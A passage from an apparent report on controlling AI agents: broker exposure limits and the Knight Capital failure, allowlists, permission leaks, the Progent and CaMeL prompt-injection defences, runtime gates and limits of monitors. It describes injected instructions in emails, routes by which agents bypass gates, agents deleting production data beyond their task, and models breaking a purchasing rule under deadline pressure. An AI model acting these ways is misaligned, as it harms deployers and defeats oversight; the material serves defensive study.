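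Suppose a broker gives a hedge fund a credit limit of $10 million. The fund's algorithm orders $6 million of shares, and the broker's software lets the order through. A minute later the algorithm orders another $5 million, and the software rejects it because the total would be $11 million. The software needs only the price, the quantity and a running total, not the reason for the trade.

These controls must be under the broker's "direct and exclusive control", so the fund can't raise its own limit. A broker can hand some of the legal compliance checks, but not the financial ones, to a customer that is also a registered broker, though it remains responsible for the checks it hands over. The broker must also keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule.

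The controls keep the broker's exposure within a known bound, whatever the algorithm does. They don't ensure that the trades are sensible, and the fund could still lose its whole $10 million. Exposure can also understate the possible loss, since someone who sells borrowed shares loses more the higher the price climbs. And the law requires only that the controls be "reasonably designed", so they can still fail.

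### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

The controls failed at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The SEC (2013) brought its first enforcement action under the rule against Knight. The details come from the settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

Knight used a program called SMARS to send orders to exchanges. SMARS split each customer's order, known as a parent order, into smaller child orders. It still contained an old function, Power Peg, that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg relied on a counter to track when a parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

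In late July 2012, Knight installed new code in SMARS so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The new code reused a yes-or-no setting that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician forgot to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and Knight had no procedure for a second person to check the work. When orders with that setting arrived on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg. Without its counter, Power Peg kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already complete.

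In about 45 minutes, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, covering 397 million shares in 154 companies. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that had it, which made those servers run Power Peg too. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had sold but didn't own. It lost more than $460 million and later paid a $12 million penalty.

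Power Peg was a program with no AI in it, but it caused the same kind of problem as an agent that takes an unlisted step. Nobody at Knight had chosen or approved what it did that morning. A limit on exposure is meant for this situation because it doesn't depend on anyone foreseeing the cause.

### Where Knight's checks were

Knight had several controls, but none of them could stop orders on their way out of SMARS.

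| Control | What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the orders |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting mistaken orders | Checks in the systems that fed orders into SMARS | SMARS created the extra orders after those checks |
| Price limit | A cap 9.5% away from the best quoted price | It didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened, including the 212 |
| Capital threshold | A $2 million limit on the account where the unmatched trades collected | No software blocked new orders when the account passed the limit |
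| Monitoring | A screen that showed positions after each trade | It gave no alerts, didn't display the limits and fell behind in heavy trading |

Knight's systems had also sent staff 97 automated emails about an error that mentioned Power Peg before the market opened that morning. The emails weren't designed as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

An automatic limit in the right place would have stopped Knight's orders quickly. Knight's unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, growing by an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, orders would have reached the $2 million limit in about a second, and even a $100 million limit for the whole firm would have stopped them in about 40 seconds. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its positions, so at the same rate it would have lost about $7 million on $100 million. These figures are rough, since the trades didn't arrive evenly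 and Knight might have chosen a higher limit.

Knight didn't have the limit that the rule required, so its loss is poor evidence against limiting exposure. The loss does give some reason not to rely on reviews and certificates. Knight's compliance department had listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that they worked, and concluded that the firm complied, without considering what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. The chief executive then signed a certificate that mistakenly said Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and didn't notice that it should have said the controls did comply.

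Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks used leftover test data in live trading and lost almost $7.5 million. Knight fixed that desk's system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

The rule doesn't require a broker to list trades, but the broker still has to know every system that can send an order to an exchange, so that it can put a check after each one. Knight's written description of its systems left out an important trading desk until July 2012, nearly a year after the rule took effect. Still, a firm can realistically list its trading systems, and that list changes far less often than the trades.

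### What makes the limit possible

The method works because trading has three features that many other activities lack.

Whatever strategy an algorithm follows, it can affect the market only by sending orders, which all have the same form, and software can read the price and quantity of each one. The harm is also measured in money, so the software can add up thousands of unrelated orders and compare the total with a limit. Finally, the algorithm can reach the exchange only through the broker, who can refuse its orders.

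Even in trading, money measures only some of the harm. On the morning of Knight's failure, the prices of 37 stocks moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half of the trading in them. Some other investors got worse prices as a result, and a limit on Knight's own exposure would have protected them only indirectly. Knight also broke rules on short selling, because it hadn't arranged to borrow the shares it sold. The market access rule requires separate checks for legal compliance, and a programmer has to write one for each known prohibition.

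Individual limits also don't control what many traders do together. Seven House Democrats, led by Foster and Sherman (2026), warned the SEC in a letter that AI agents trained on similar data might make similar trades and increase volatility. If 10,000 customers each gave an agent $5,000, the agents could sell $50 million of the same stock within minutes without any agent exceeding its limit.

### An agent that buys goods, sends email and edits files

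Suppose a small business has an agent that buys supplies, answers email and edits the company's files. Buying is the task most like trading.

Robinhood, a US brokerage, limits agents' trading and spending in this way. Robinhood (2026) announced in May that customers could connect their own AI agents to a separate trading account, where an agent can use only the money the customer deposits. Customers can also give an agent a virtual credit card with a spending limit that the agent can't change, and can choose whether to approve each purchase. Robinhood states that it doesn't "control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit" the agents. Customers therefore bear the losses, but the limits work without supervision, so an agent whose card has a $200 limit can't spend $2,000 on it, whatever the agent is trying to do.

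If the agent only buys shares outright, it cannot lose more than the deposit. Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026) reports that Robinhood added options soon after the launch. Some options trades can lose more than the trader put in, so a broker that allowed them would have to limit the positions as well as the deposit.

A spending limit also doesn't prevent harms that have little to do with price. The business's agent could stay within $200 and still buy a dangerous chemical or give the owner's address to a fraudulent shop. The limit also works only if the card is the agent's only way to pay. Robinhood keeps the customer's main card number from the agent, but an agent that reads the customer's email might find the number there, much as the PocketOS agent found a token in an unrelated file.

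Emails share a basic format, with a recipient, text and perhaps an attachment, but there is no single scale for measuring the harm they do. The business could cap the agent at 50 emails a day to stop it from flooding customers with messages, but in the quarterly-report example, the agent leaked customer information with a single email. If the agent can also browse the web or run code, it can send the same information through an online form, bypassing the mail server.

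File edits are even harder to limit. Software can count how many files an agent changes, but that count is a poor measure of the damage. Deleting one line from a settings file might take a website offline, while rewriting a hundred old drafts might harm nobody.

Backups can partly substitute for a measure. If the business copies its files every hour and, unlike PocketOS, keeps the copies where the agent can't reach them, the agent can destroy at most an hour's work. But restoring a file doesn't undo what happened while it was wrong. If the agent changes a bank account number in the payroll file at 9:10 and the payroll program runs at 9:30, the money goes to the wrong account before anyone restores the 9:00 copy.

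The business could try to create a common measure by assigning points to actions, but someone would still have to list the categories and choose their weights in advance. For example, an email to a colleague might count as 1 point, an email to an outsider as 20 and a deleted file as 50, with a limit of 100 points a day. Emailing the whole customer database to an outsider would then count as 20 points, the same as a thank-you note. To tell them apart, software would have to judge the content of each action, which the market access rule does not require of a broker's software.

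### What financial regulators have said about agents

In April 2026, three US banking regulators, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, replaced their main guidance on how banks should test and monitor their models, such as those that estimate credit risk. The previous guidance dated from 2011. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) states that the new guidance does not cover generative and agentic AI models because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The agencies said they planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

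The guidance's definition of a model suggests another difficulty, because it covers methods that turn data into "quantitative estimates", such as the probability that a borrower will default. A bank can later compare that estimate with what happened, but an agent that closes an account or emails a customer hasn't produced an estimate to check. Excluding such agents may make little practical difference, though, since the guidance isn't enforceable even for the models it covers.

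The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage firms, holds that its existing rules apply whatever technology a firm uses. FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) warns that AI agents may exceed the scope and authority their users intended and that their work may be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider how to track and restrict agents' actions and where to involve a person. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, Ruppert, a senior FINRA official, describes the kinds of agent that firms have begun to explore, including some that devise trading strategies and carry out the trades. Ruppert presents these as observations that create no new requirements.

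FINRA's next report, published on 7 December 2026, was more specific. According to *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (Almazora, 2026), FINRA suggests that firms give agents narrow access, keep detailed logs, make clear who can shut an agent down, and keep agents out of systems for trading, payments and changing accounts. Keeping agents out of these systems altogether is stricter than limiting exposure. It would keep them away from trading, where limits on exposure work best, but leave them free to send emails, where such limits hardly work. FINRA may still be right to be cautious, since a firm's own agent could do far more damage in a payment system than a customer's agent with a $200 card.

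The SEC has said less about agents. In June, Foster and Sherman asked it whether it had required limits on funding, positions or order sizes for agents' trades, and whether a broker's duties change when a customer uses someone else's agent. When the SEC (2026) announced its examination priorities in October, it included "super intelligence and other advanced technologies" but didn't mention agents.

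The text of the market access rule largely settles the second question. The rule applies to orders and makes no exception for those that software chose, so the broker that sends an agent's order to an exchange has to check it like any other. The rule doesn't settle whether the broker must also consider if the trade suits the customer, or whether the agent's developer has any obligation to the customer.

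## Allowlists of tools and commands

A limit on total exposure hardly works for emails or file edits, so a deployer can instead limit which of these actions the agent can take. An allowlist does this by having software enforce the list written in advance.

### Refusing whatever is not listed

NIST's control CM-7(5), reprinted in myctrl.tools' *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*, requires allowlists for ordinary programs on federal systems in the moderate and high tiers. The organisation identifies the programs that can run on a system, blocks all others by default and reviews the list at intervals it chooses. Under FedRAMP, the US government's approval scheme for cloud services, the strictest tier requires a review at least every quarter or when something changes, according to Cloudaware's *CM-7(5) Authorized Software*.

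Traditional antivirus software instead blocks programs that someone has identified as harmful and lets the rest run, so a new malicious program can get through. Sedgewick, Souppaya and Scarfone (2015) explain in *Guide to Application Whitelisting* that an allowlist can stop most malware, including unknown malware, because it doesn't have to recognise a program as harmful. Likewise, an agent with no tool for deleting storage volumes and no other way to reach them can't delete one, whatever it decides or an attacker tells it. Kaptein and colleagues call this genuine enforcement because it removes every path that contains the forbidden action.

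This certainty depends on how the software recognises a listed item. Sedgewick and colleagues advise against relying on filenames, because a malicious program can take the name of a permitted one. They prefer to combine a digital signature, which identifies the publisher, with a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if the file changes. Agents' tools raise the same problem when they run on someone else's server. A deployer could hash each tool's description and refuse any tool whose description changed, but the server's operator could still change what a tool does without changing its description.

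Sedgewick and colleagues also warn that an organisation will need dedicated staff to maintain an allowlist. They consider allowlisting most practical on centrally managed computers with a consistent workload, such as a public kiosk that runs only a web browser. They recommend first running the allowlisting software in a monitoring mode to see how it behaves, and a deployer could do the same with an agent's allowlist.

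### Four levels of list

An allowlist for an agent can restrict which tools it uses, what arguments it passes to them, which destinations it can reach, or which actions it can take for a particular task.

| Level | Example entry | What the software refuses | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | "Send email" | Any tool not on the list, such as one that deletes files | An email to anyone about anything |
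| Arguments | "Query the customer database for this quarter's sales only" | A query for customers' home addresses | Emailing the sales figures to an outsider |
| Destinations | "Email company addresses only" | An email to an outside address | An email to a company mailing list that includes an outside accountant |
| One task | "For this report, query both databases, draw charts and email the finance director" | A web search, a script or an email to the mailing list | A report to the finance director with details that the director shouldn't see |

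The tool catalogue that a provider documents under the EU AI Act is a first-level list. A list at each further level blocks more actions, but writing one requires more knowledge of the work. The destination rule fails in Run B because the mailing list has a company address. To catch this, whoever wrote the rule would have had to check the mailing list's members.

None of the entries in the table depends on what the agent did earlier in the run. A condition like that requires a different kind of rule. The entries also do little to restrict content. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) gives the example of a system that is allowed to send email. Hidden instructions could still lead the agent to send sensitive data in a plausible message.

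### What a list of permissions does not reveal

An allowlist shows what each agent can do now, but some permitted steps may change the permissions. Suppose a company's reporting agent can read the customer database but can't send email, and its mail agent can send email but can't read the database. Either agent can create helper agents and give any helper a permission it has itself.

| | Customer database | Outside email |
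|---|---|---|
| Reporting agent | Read | |
| Mail agent | | Send |
| Helper, after both agents have shared their permissions | Read | Send |

The company approved only the first two rows, under which neither agent can both take customer data out of the database and email it. After three permitted steps, a helper can do both.

*Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) studies tables like this one. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell contains the subject's rights to that object. A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if so, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects and objects. A right leaks if a command enters it in a cell that didn't contain it before. Harrison and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could determine,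 for any such system and any starting table, whether a given right could ever leak.

They proved that no such algorithm exists. Their proof constructs a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each square of the tape becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject holds over itself. Another right marks the machine's position and current state. Each move becomes a command that removes some rights and adds others, and when the machine reaches an unused part of the tape, a command creates a new subject. One particular right leaks if and only if the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can determine for every Turing machine whether it will reach that state, so none can determine for every protection system whether a right will leak.

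Harrison and colleagues cautioned that someone might still prove a particular system safe. Some restricted kinds of system also have a general method:

- If each command performs only one operation, an algorithm can always answer the question, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic.
- If no command can create anything, an algorithm can also answer it, but the time required probably grows exponentially with the size of the system.
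- O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* describes a system that Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented in the same year, for which the time grows only in proportion to the system's size.

Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational Work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later corrected two errors in the 1976 paper. The main result still held, and they showed that it also applies to the narrower question of whether a particular subject can gain a right to a particular object.

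When an agent creates a sub-agent, it adds a row to the table, and when it passes on an access token, it fills in a cell. If a platform lets agents do both under arbitrary rules, no general method can reliably tell an approver what the agents might eventually reach. The platform can avoid this by restricting the rules, for instance by letting a sub-agent receive permissions only from the agent that created it, and only ones that agent holds. No sub-agent can then have a permission that the first agent lacked, so an approver can assess the whole group by looking at the first agent. Under this restriction, the mail agent in the example could no longer add a permission to the reporting agent's helper.

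This works only if the table is complete. PocketOS's table would probably not have listed the right to delete production data, because nobody knew what the token in the unrelated file allowed. The table also tracks only permissions, so it misses information passed between agents. The reporting agent could put customers' names in a message to the mail agent, which could then email them to an outsider without any change in either agent's permissions.

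### A general-purpose tool on the list

Suppose an agent's allowlist has twenty narrow tools, none of which can delete a file. If a company adds a command line so that the agent can convert spreadsheets, the agent can now delete files too. Removing any of the narrow tools may not restrict the agent at all, because the command line can probably do the same work. An assessor therefore learns the most about such a list from its broadest entry.

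The company could allow only certain commands. But many commands can do more than the person who approved them had in mind, and people have used permitted programs to do things the list was meant to prevent. NIST's guidance on CM-7(5) acknowledges that attacks can get around lists of whole applications, and suggests that organisations break programs into smaller parts and monitor those.

An agent that is refused an action may also look for another route. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions may push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. An agent with only narrow tools will often have no other route, but one with a command line may find several.

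If the agent needs a general-purpose tool, the company can list the files and network addresses the tool may reach, much as Cloudflare limits agents' code by running it in a sealed environment. Removing the tool would be safer, but the agent would probably complete fewer tasks, as a programming agent did when Xia and colleagues stopped it from writing its own tools.

### Progent and lists that change during a task

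A language model can write a new allowlist for every request, which a person can't do. In the system described in *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a model drafts rules about tools and their arguments for each task, and ordinary software checks every tool call against them and blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. At first, the rules allow only a search for that email. The task on the list is to summarize the user's recent emails and post the summary to the user's account on Slack, a workplace messaging service, so the rules have to expand to let the agent read emails and post to Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow to allow posts to that account only. One of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If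 the agent obeys, the software blocks the call and returns an error message, and the agent goes on to post the summary.

The model that drafts the rules reads the same emails, so an attacker could fool it too. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that checks whether the new rules allow any call that the old ones did not. If they allow none, the update takes effect automatically. Otherwise, it needs approval, either from a person or from a setting the user chose in advance.

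Shi and colleagues tested Progent on two sets of simulated tasks in which attackers hide instructions in the data the agent reads. The agent ran on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

| Benchmark | Protection | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | Rules fixed at the start of each task | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
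| AgentDojo | Rules updated, with a person reviewing the first rules and every expansion | 0% |
| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Rules updated, with every expansion approved automatically | 3.9% |

The agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. A simpler defence, which chose a set of tools for each task but ignored their arguments, stopped fewer attacks and let the agent complete fewer tasks. It had to either remove the email tool or let the agent email anyone. Newer models resist more attacks by themselves, but Progent still reduced the attack success rate with Claude Sonnet 4 from 6.8% to 0.5%.

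The 1.0% figure doesn't test Progent's main guarantee, that permissions can't grow without approval, because Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to imitate a careless user. The result mostly shows that the model drafted good rules. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that hidden instructions could lead the update mechanism to loosen the rules. A careful approver would prevent that, and in the test that reached 0%, Shi and colleagues assumed an approver with strong security awareness. Only 6% of updates needed approval, so an approver would have few to read. But in Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

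Progent can't stop an attack that uses only the calls a task requires, such as text on a web page that leads a shopping agent to choose the attacker's product. It also doesn't cover false statements in the agent's answers, or agents that work by clicking on a screen, since its rules can't identify what the agent clicks on.

The benchmarks measure resistance to attackers, but the agents at AWS and PocketOS caused damage with no attacker involved. Rules for each task might have blocked those deletions too. But a model asked to draft rules for "fix this fault" could reasonably have allowed the agent to delete and rebuild an environment, because that is an ordinary way to fix a fault.

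### CaMeL and plans fixed in advance

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), doesn't let the list grow during a task. It divides the work between two language models (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The first, the planner, sees only the user's request and trusted information, such as tool descriptions, and writes a program for the whole task. The second reads untrusted material, such as emails and web pages, but has no tools. A separate software interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls.

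Suppose a user asks for a summary of yesterday's meeting notes to be sent to Julie, a colleague. The planner writes a program that fetches the notes, has the second model summarise them, and emails the summary to Julie. If the notes contain a hidden instruction to send a copy to a stranger, the second model might try to follow it, but it can't add a second email to the program. Untrusted material can affect which of the program's existing branches runs, but it can't create a new one.

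An attacker could still tamper with the data that the program uses. If the user had asked the agent to send the summary to whoever chaired the meeting, the address would come from the notes, and an attacker could have changed it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how CaMeL protects against this. It labels each piece of data with its source and the people allowed to read it, and checks those labels against a policy before each tool call. It can therefore refuse to send private notes to an address that doesn't belong to a permitted reader.

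CaMeL's program lists the actions for one task in advance and, unlike a list of tools, also specifies their order. A reviewer could read it before it runs, much like a change request. If Kiro had worked this way, its decision to delete the environment would have appeared in a program before the deletion happened. But CaMeL doesn't require anyone to review the program, and a planner can write a harmful one by mistake. CaMeL guarantees only that nothing the agent reads later can add an action to the program.

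The guarantee also doesn't carry over automatically to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that when one agent's instructions to another include material the first has read, the second treats that material as trusted. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data between agents separately. In their tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL individually and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Given the 0.2% figure, few attacks in the benchmark probably exploited the weakness, but the researchers also built one that did. Agents completed fewer tasks with multi-CaMeL, but only modestly fewer with the strongest models.

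### Tasks that an agent can plan only along the way

CaMeL's planner couldn't write a useful program for the to-do list in the Progent example, because it isn't allowed to read the email that contains the list. The user wants the agent to follow the instructions in one email and ignore those in another, but both arrive as untrusted data.

Such tasks are rare in AgentDojo, the benchmark on which CaMeL looked practical. *AgentDyn* (2026) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all attacks on AgentDojo while still completing many tasks, but that only 6 of the benchmark's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan as it works. The rarity of such tasks probably also explains why Progent's initial rules, without updates, achieved about 96% of its total reduction in successful attacks on AgentDojo. Outside the benchmark, an agent often needs to follow instructions it comes across, such as a request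 on a checkout page to log in first.

*AgentDyn* introduced a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. An updated version of *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of them. All the defences it compared, including its own, did poorly, so the result reflects the benchmark's difficulty as well as CaMeL's design. But a score of zero is expected for a planner that has to finish its program before the details of the task are available.

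A planner can try to cover every possibility in advance. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applies this to agents that operate a desktop computer, where the planner has to prepare for whatever might appear on the screen.

| Average per plan | AgentDojo tasks | Desktop tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 52 | 213 |
| Tool calls | 5 | 41 |
| Branches | 4 | 40 |
| Branches that depend on a language model's judgement | 2 | 24 |

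A plan with 40 branches is still a finite list, but it is much harder to review. If each branch were an independent yes-or-no choice, the plan would allow about a trillion paths. The real number is smaller because some branches exclude others, but a reviewer still couldn't check them all. As a plan covers more situations, a reviewer who approves it knows less about what the agent will do. An attacker also gains more influence, because false information on the screen could determine which branch runs.

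Software could do some of the reviewing, but *Operationalizing CaMeL* points out that CaMeL's programs are hard to analyse before they run. The planner writes them in a restricted form of Python, which still has features that make a program's behaviour hard to predict. The paper recommends a purpose-built language with simple conditions and limits on how often a program can repeat a step. As with the protection systems of 1976, restricting what a program can express makes it easier to prove what the program will do but rules out some useful programs.

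A company could therefore use fixed plans for predictable work, such as sending a standard report to a known recipient. For a task like the to-do list, it would have to let the agent gain permissions during the run, and a person or a system would have to judge each request as it came up.

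## Checking each action before it runs

A runtime gate checks every action an agent proposes and can take into account what the agent has already done. A broker's pre-trade check is a simple gate, because it compares each order with a running total. An office agent does many more kinds of things, so its gate needs more varied rules.

### How a gate handles one email

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) clearly specifies the steps such a gate must take, but reports no test results. These steps would apply at the end of Run B in the quarterly-report example, when the agent tries to email its report to a mailing list that includes an outside accountant.

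1. The gate intercepts the tool call before it reaches the email program and reads the recipient, text and attachments.
2. It gathers the context: who the agent is working for, what that person asked for, what the agent has done so far and how sensitive the data was. Some rules also need facts about the organisation, such as what its other agents have read.
3. It applies the company's rules to the call and its context.
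4. It allows the email, blocks it, alters it, refers it to a person or holds it until more information arrives.
5. It records the call, the context, the decision and the outcome in a log that would reveal later tampering.

One of Errico's sample rules blocks email to any outside address once the agent has read personal data. In Run B, a gate that looked up the members of the mailing list could block the email, or remove the customer records and send the rest of the report.

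The gate holds an action when it has too little information to allow or refuse it. In Errico's example, an agent tries to replace a system's credentials outside the usual maintenance hours, after an ambiguous request. The change might be legitimate, so the gate holds it until a person or another system supplies the missing facts.

### Why the gate has to be outside the agent

A company could skip the gate and write its rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each task. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested this with twelve models acting as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt mentioned an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000, and the assistant had to recommend one of five suppliers of toner cartridges. The two suppliers with the environmental certificate charged nearly twice as much as the others.

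Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the size of the fine. Across all versions, the most compliant model chose a certified supplier 89.5% of the time and the least compliant 43.5%. Gemini 3 Flash complied every time when the prompt said that the regulation required certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty. When the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, its compliance fell to 34%. The cheapest certified supplier cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one, so with an audit unlikely, breaking the rule was cheaper on average.

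Deadlines had the largest effect. In a version with neutral wording and a small fine, an employee told the assistant that the purchase was urgent, and all twelve models complied with the law 9% of the time or less. Okamoto and colleagues then added an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked. Only Qwen 3.5 Flash returned to 100% compliance, and three models stayed at zero.

These figures probably overstate the problem for a well-written prompt and a strong model. Models given the neutral wording learned only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases, so they could reasonably have been unsure what it required. Ten of the twelve models were open-weight, and each combination of conditions had at most 25 trials. But as Kaptein and colleagues point out, a prompt can only make a violation less likely. A gate on the company's ordering system could check each supplier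 against a list of certified ones and reject any order from a supplier not on it, however urgent the request.

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, gives two conditions that any such monitor must meet. The program being watched must not be able to interfere with the monitor, and the monitor must receive a correct and complete account of what the program does. A check inside the agent's code may fail the first condition, because an agent that can write code might rewrite or avoid it. Whether the gate meets the second condition depends on where the company puts it, and Errico compares four places.

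| Location of the gate | What it can see | How an action could bypass it |
|---|---|---|
| A gateway between the agent and its tools | Each call and its arguments, but the user's request only if other software passes it on | A direct web request or a shell command |
| Code added to the agent's software | The user's request, the conversation and each call that passes through the added code | A call through some other part of the software |
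| The operating system | Files opened, programs started and network connections made, but not their purpose | A flaw in the core of the operating system, or a program on another machine |
| The provider's own service | Whatever the provider shares with the customer | Any tool that the provider left out of the check |

The PocketOS deletion shows why the gate's location matters. An agent with a command line could send the token it found straight to the hosting company, bypassing any gateway. A gate in the operating system would detect the connection, but encryption would usually hide whether the agent was deleting a volume or changing a web domain. Errico therefore recommends putting gates in more than one location, and doesn't accept an operating-system gate alone as meeting the specification.

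*Tether* (2026) tries to close this gap for coding agents. It traces the requests that programs make to the operating system, infers what the agent is doing from them, and applies rules that depend on earlier actions. On two benchmarks, it caught every violation and wrongly flagged 2.3% to 5.0% of harmless runs. Those figures cover only runs whose actions it could model, so they reveal little about the unfamiliar actions that cause the most concern.

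### Rules that depend on the path

Kaptein and colleagues give a general form for the rules a gate applies, which they call policies. Each policy is a function with four inputs:

π(A, P, s\*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

A is the agent, including its registered purpose and owner. P is its path so far, s\* is the action it proposes, and Σ is the information the organisation keeps about all its agents. The result is the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs must produce the same result, so an auditor can reproduce any decision.

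Suppose a company grades its data from 0 for public to 4 for most confidential, and its customer database has grade 3. When an agent is about to send something outside the company, one of the policies that Kaptein and colleagues describe divides the highest grade the agent has read so far by 4. If the agent has read the customer database and nothing graded higher, the result is 0.75. For any other action, the result is 0.

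| Run | Result at the last step |
|---|---|
| Read the customer database, then email a colleague | 0 |
| Email the outside accountant without reading anything confidential | 0 |
| Email the accountant, then read the customer database | 0 |
| Read the customer database, then email the accountant | 0.75 |

If the company blocks any action that scores above 0.5, the gate stops only the last run. An allowlist of tools and addresses can't do this, because the email to the accountant uses the same tool and address whether or not the agent has read the database. The list must either always allow the email, which could let customer data leave the company, or always refuse it, which would prevent the agent from ever writing to the accountant. In the terms of Kaptein and colleagues, an allowlist of tools is a policy that ignores P, Σ and the arguments of s\*.

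The policy is still crude. It depends only on what the agent has read, so it would also block an email that merely asked the accountant for a meeting. A company could add a check of the email's content, but an agent can paraphrase confidential figures in ways that the check would miss.

A gate usually applies many policies at once. Kaptein and colleagues combine the results into one score, the probability that the action violates at least one policy:

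v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ)

With ten policies that each return 0.05, v is about 0.40, so the gate might stop an action that no single policy would have stopped. The formula also treats the policies as independent, so if two are triggered by the same fact, such as an outside address, it counts that fact twice.

The organisation chooses the scores at which the gate allows an action, steers the agent, or blocks the action and ends the task. Steering can mean pausing the run to ask a person or adding a reminder of the rule to the agent's instructions. For most policies, the gate can keep a short summary of the path instead of rereading all of it each time. The summary might include the highest grade of data read, the number of steps and whether a person has given approval.

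Kaptein and colleagues report no experiment, and two of them work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing such a gate. Kyvvu's scores rate how serious a concern is, so a score of 0.75 doesn't mean that three in four such emails are leaks. Turning the scores into probabilities would require many recorded runs with the violations marked, and there aren't enough of these yet. Kyvvu's shared record of what all the agents have done takes time to update, so the gate could miss a violation that involves several agents working at once.

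### What a gate cannot enforce

Even a gate that checks every action and applies its rules perfectly can't enforce every kind of rule. Schneider considered monitors that follow a program step by step and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor has access to the run so far, but not to what the program will do next or would have done in other circumstances. Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties.

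A safety property is a rule that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, any run that breaks the rule does so by some definite step, and nothing later can repair it. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states. In the first, the program may do anything. When the program reads a file, the monitor moves to the second, where sending is forbidden. The rule about the customer database and the accountant has the same structure. As Basin et al. (2012) note, rules that decide access from past actions are generally safety properties.

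Other rules require something to happen eventually, such as a confirmation after every payment. If an agent has paid and no confirmation has arrived, the rule isn't broken yet, because the confirmation could still come. So the monitor never reaches a step where it could find a violation and stop it.

A monitor that can delay actions has more options, such as holding the payment until the confirmation exists. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) shows why this fails for actions that an agent can't undo. If the confirmation comes only after the payment, the monitor has to release the money before anyone can tell whether the rule will hold. The only way to guarantee the rule is to block every payment, including those that would have been confirmed.

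A monitor also can't enforce rules that compare runs. For example, whether a secret influenced an agent's answer depends on what the agent would have answered if the secret had been different, and the run being monitored doesn't contain that information.

Legal duties include all of these kinds of rule.

| Legal duty | Kind of rule | What a gate can do |
|---|---|---|
| Get consent before using personal data for marketing, where consent is the legal basis | A safety property, which the agent breaks at the moment it uses the data | Block the use if the company has no record of consent |
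| Report a personal data breach to the regulator within 72 hours | A deadline, which the company breaks by doing nothing | Remind someone, but there is no action to block |
| Avoid treating job applicants differently because of their ethnic origin | A comparison between applicants | Block particular steps, such as reading certain data, but not detect the difference in treatment |

A rule that sets a deadline is a safety property, because a missed deadline happens at a definite moment. But a monitor enforces a rule by stopping the program, and time still passes after the program stops, so the monitor can't prevent a missed deadline. Schneider therefore found that some safety properties are unenforceable too.

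For the last duty in the table, a company can substitute a stricter rule that a gate can enforce. The recruitment agent that came to favour applicants living near the shop could do so only because it knew where they lived. A gate could stop it from reading addresses until the manager has chosen someone. Schneider observes that monitors said to control the flow of information work by enforcing a stronger rule that implies the one people want. With the stricter rule, the agent could no longer use addresses for legitimate purposes, such as working out travel times. The rule might also be incomplete, since an applicant's school can reveal roughly where they live.

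A gate also cannot control what happens outside the company's systems. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) points out that a safeguard can stop only events that the system controls and can base its decisions only on what it observes. If the accountant receives a permitted email and forwards it to a competitor, the gate cannot stop the forwarding.

### False alarms

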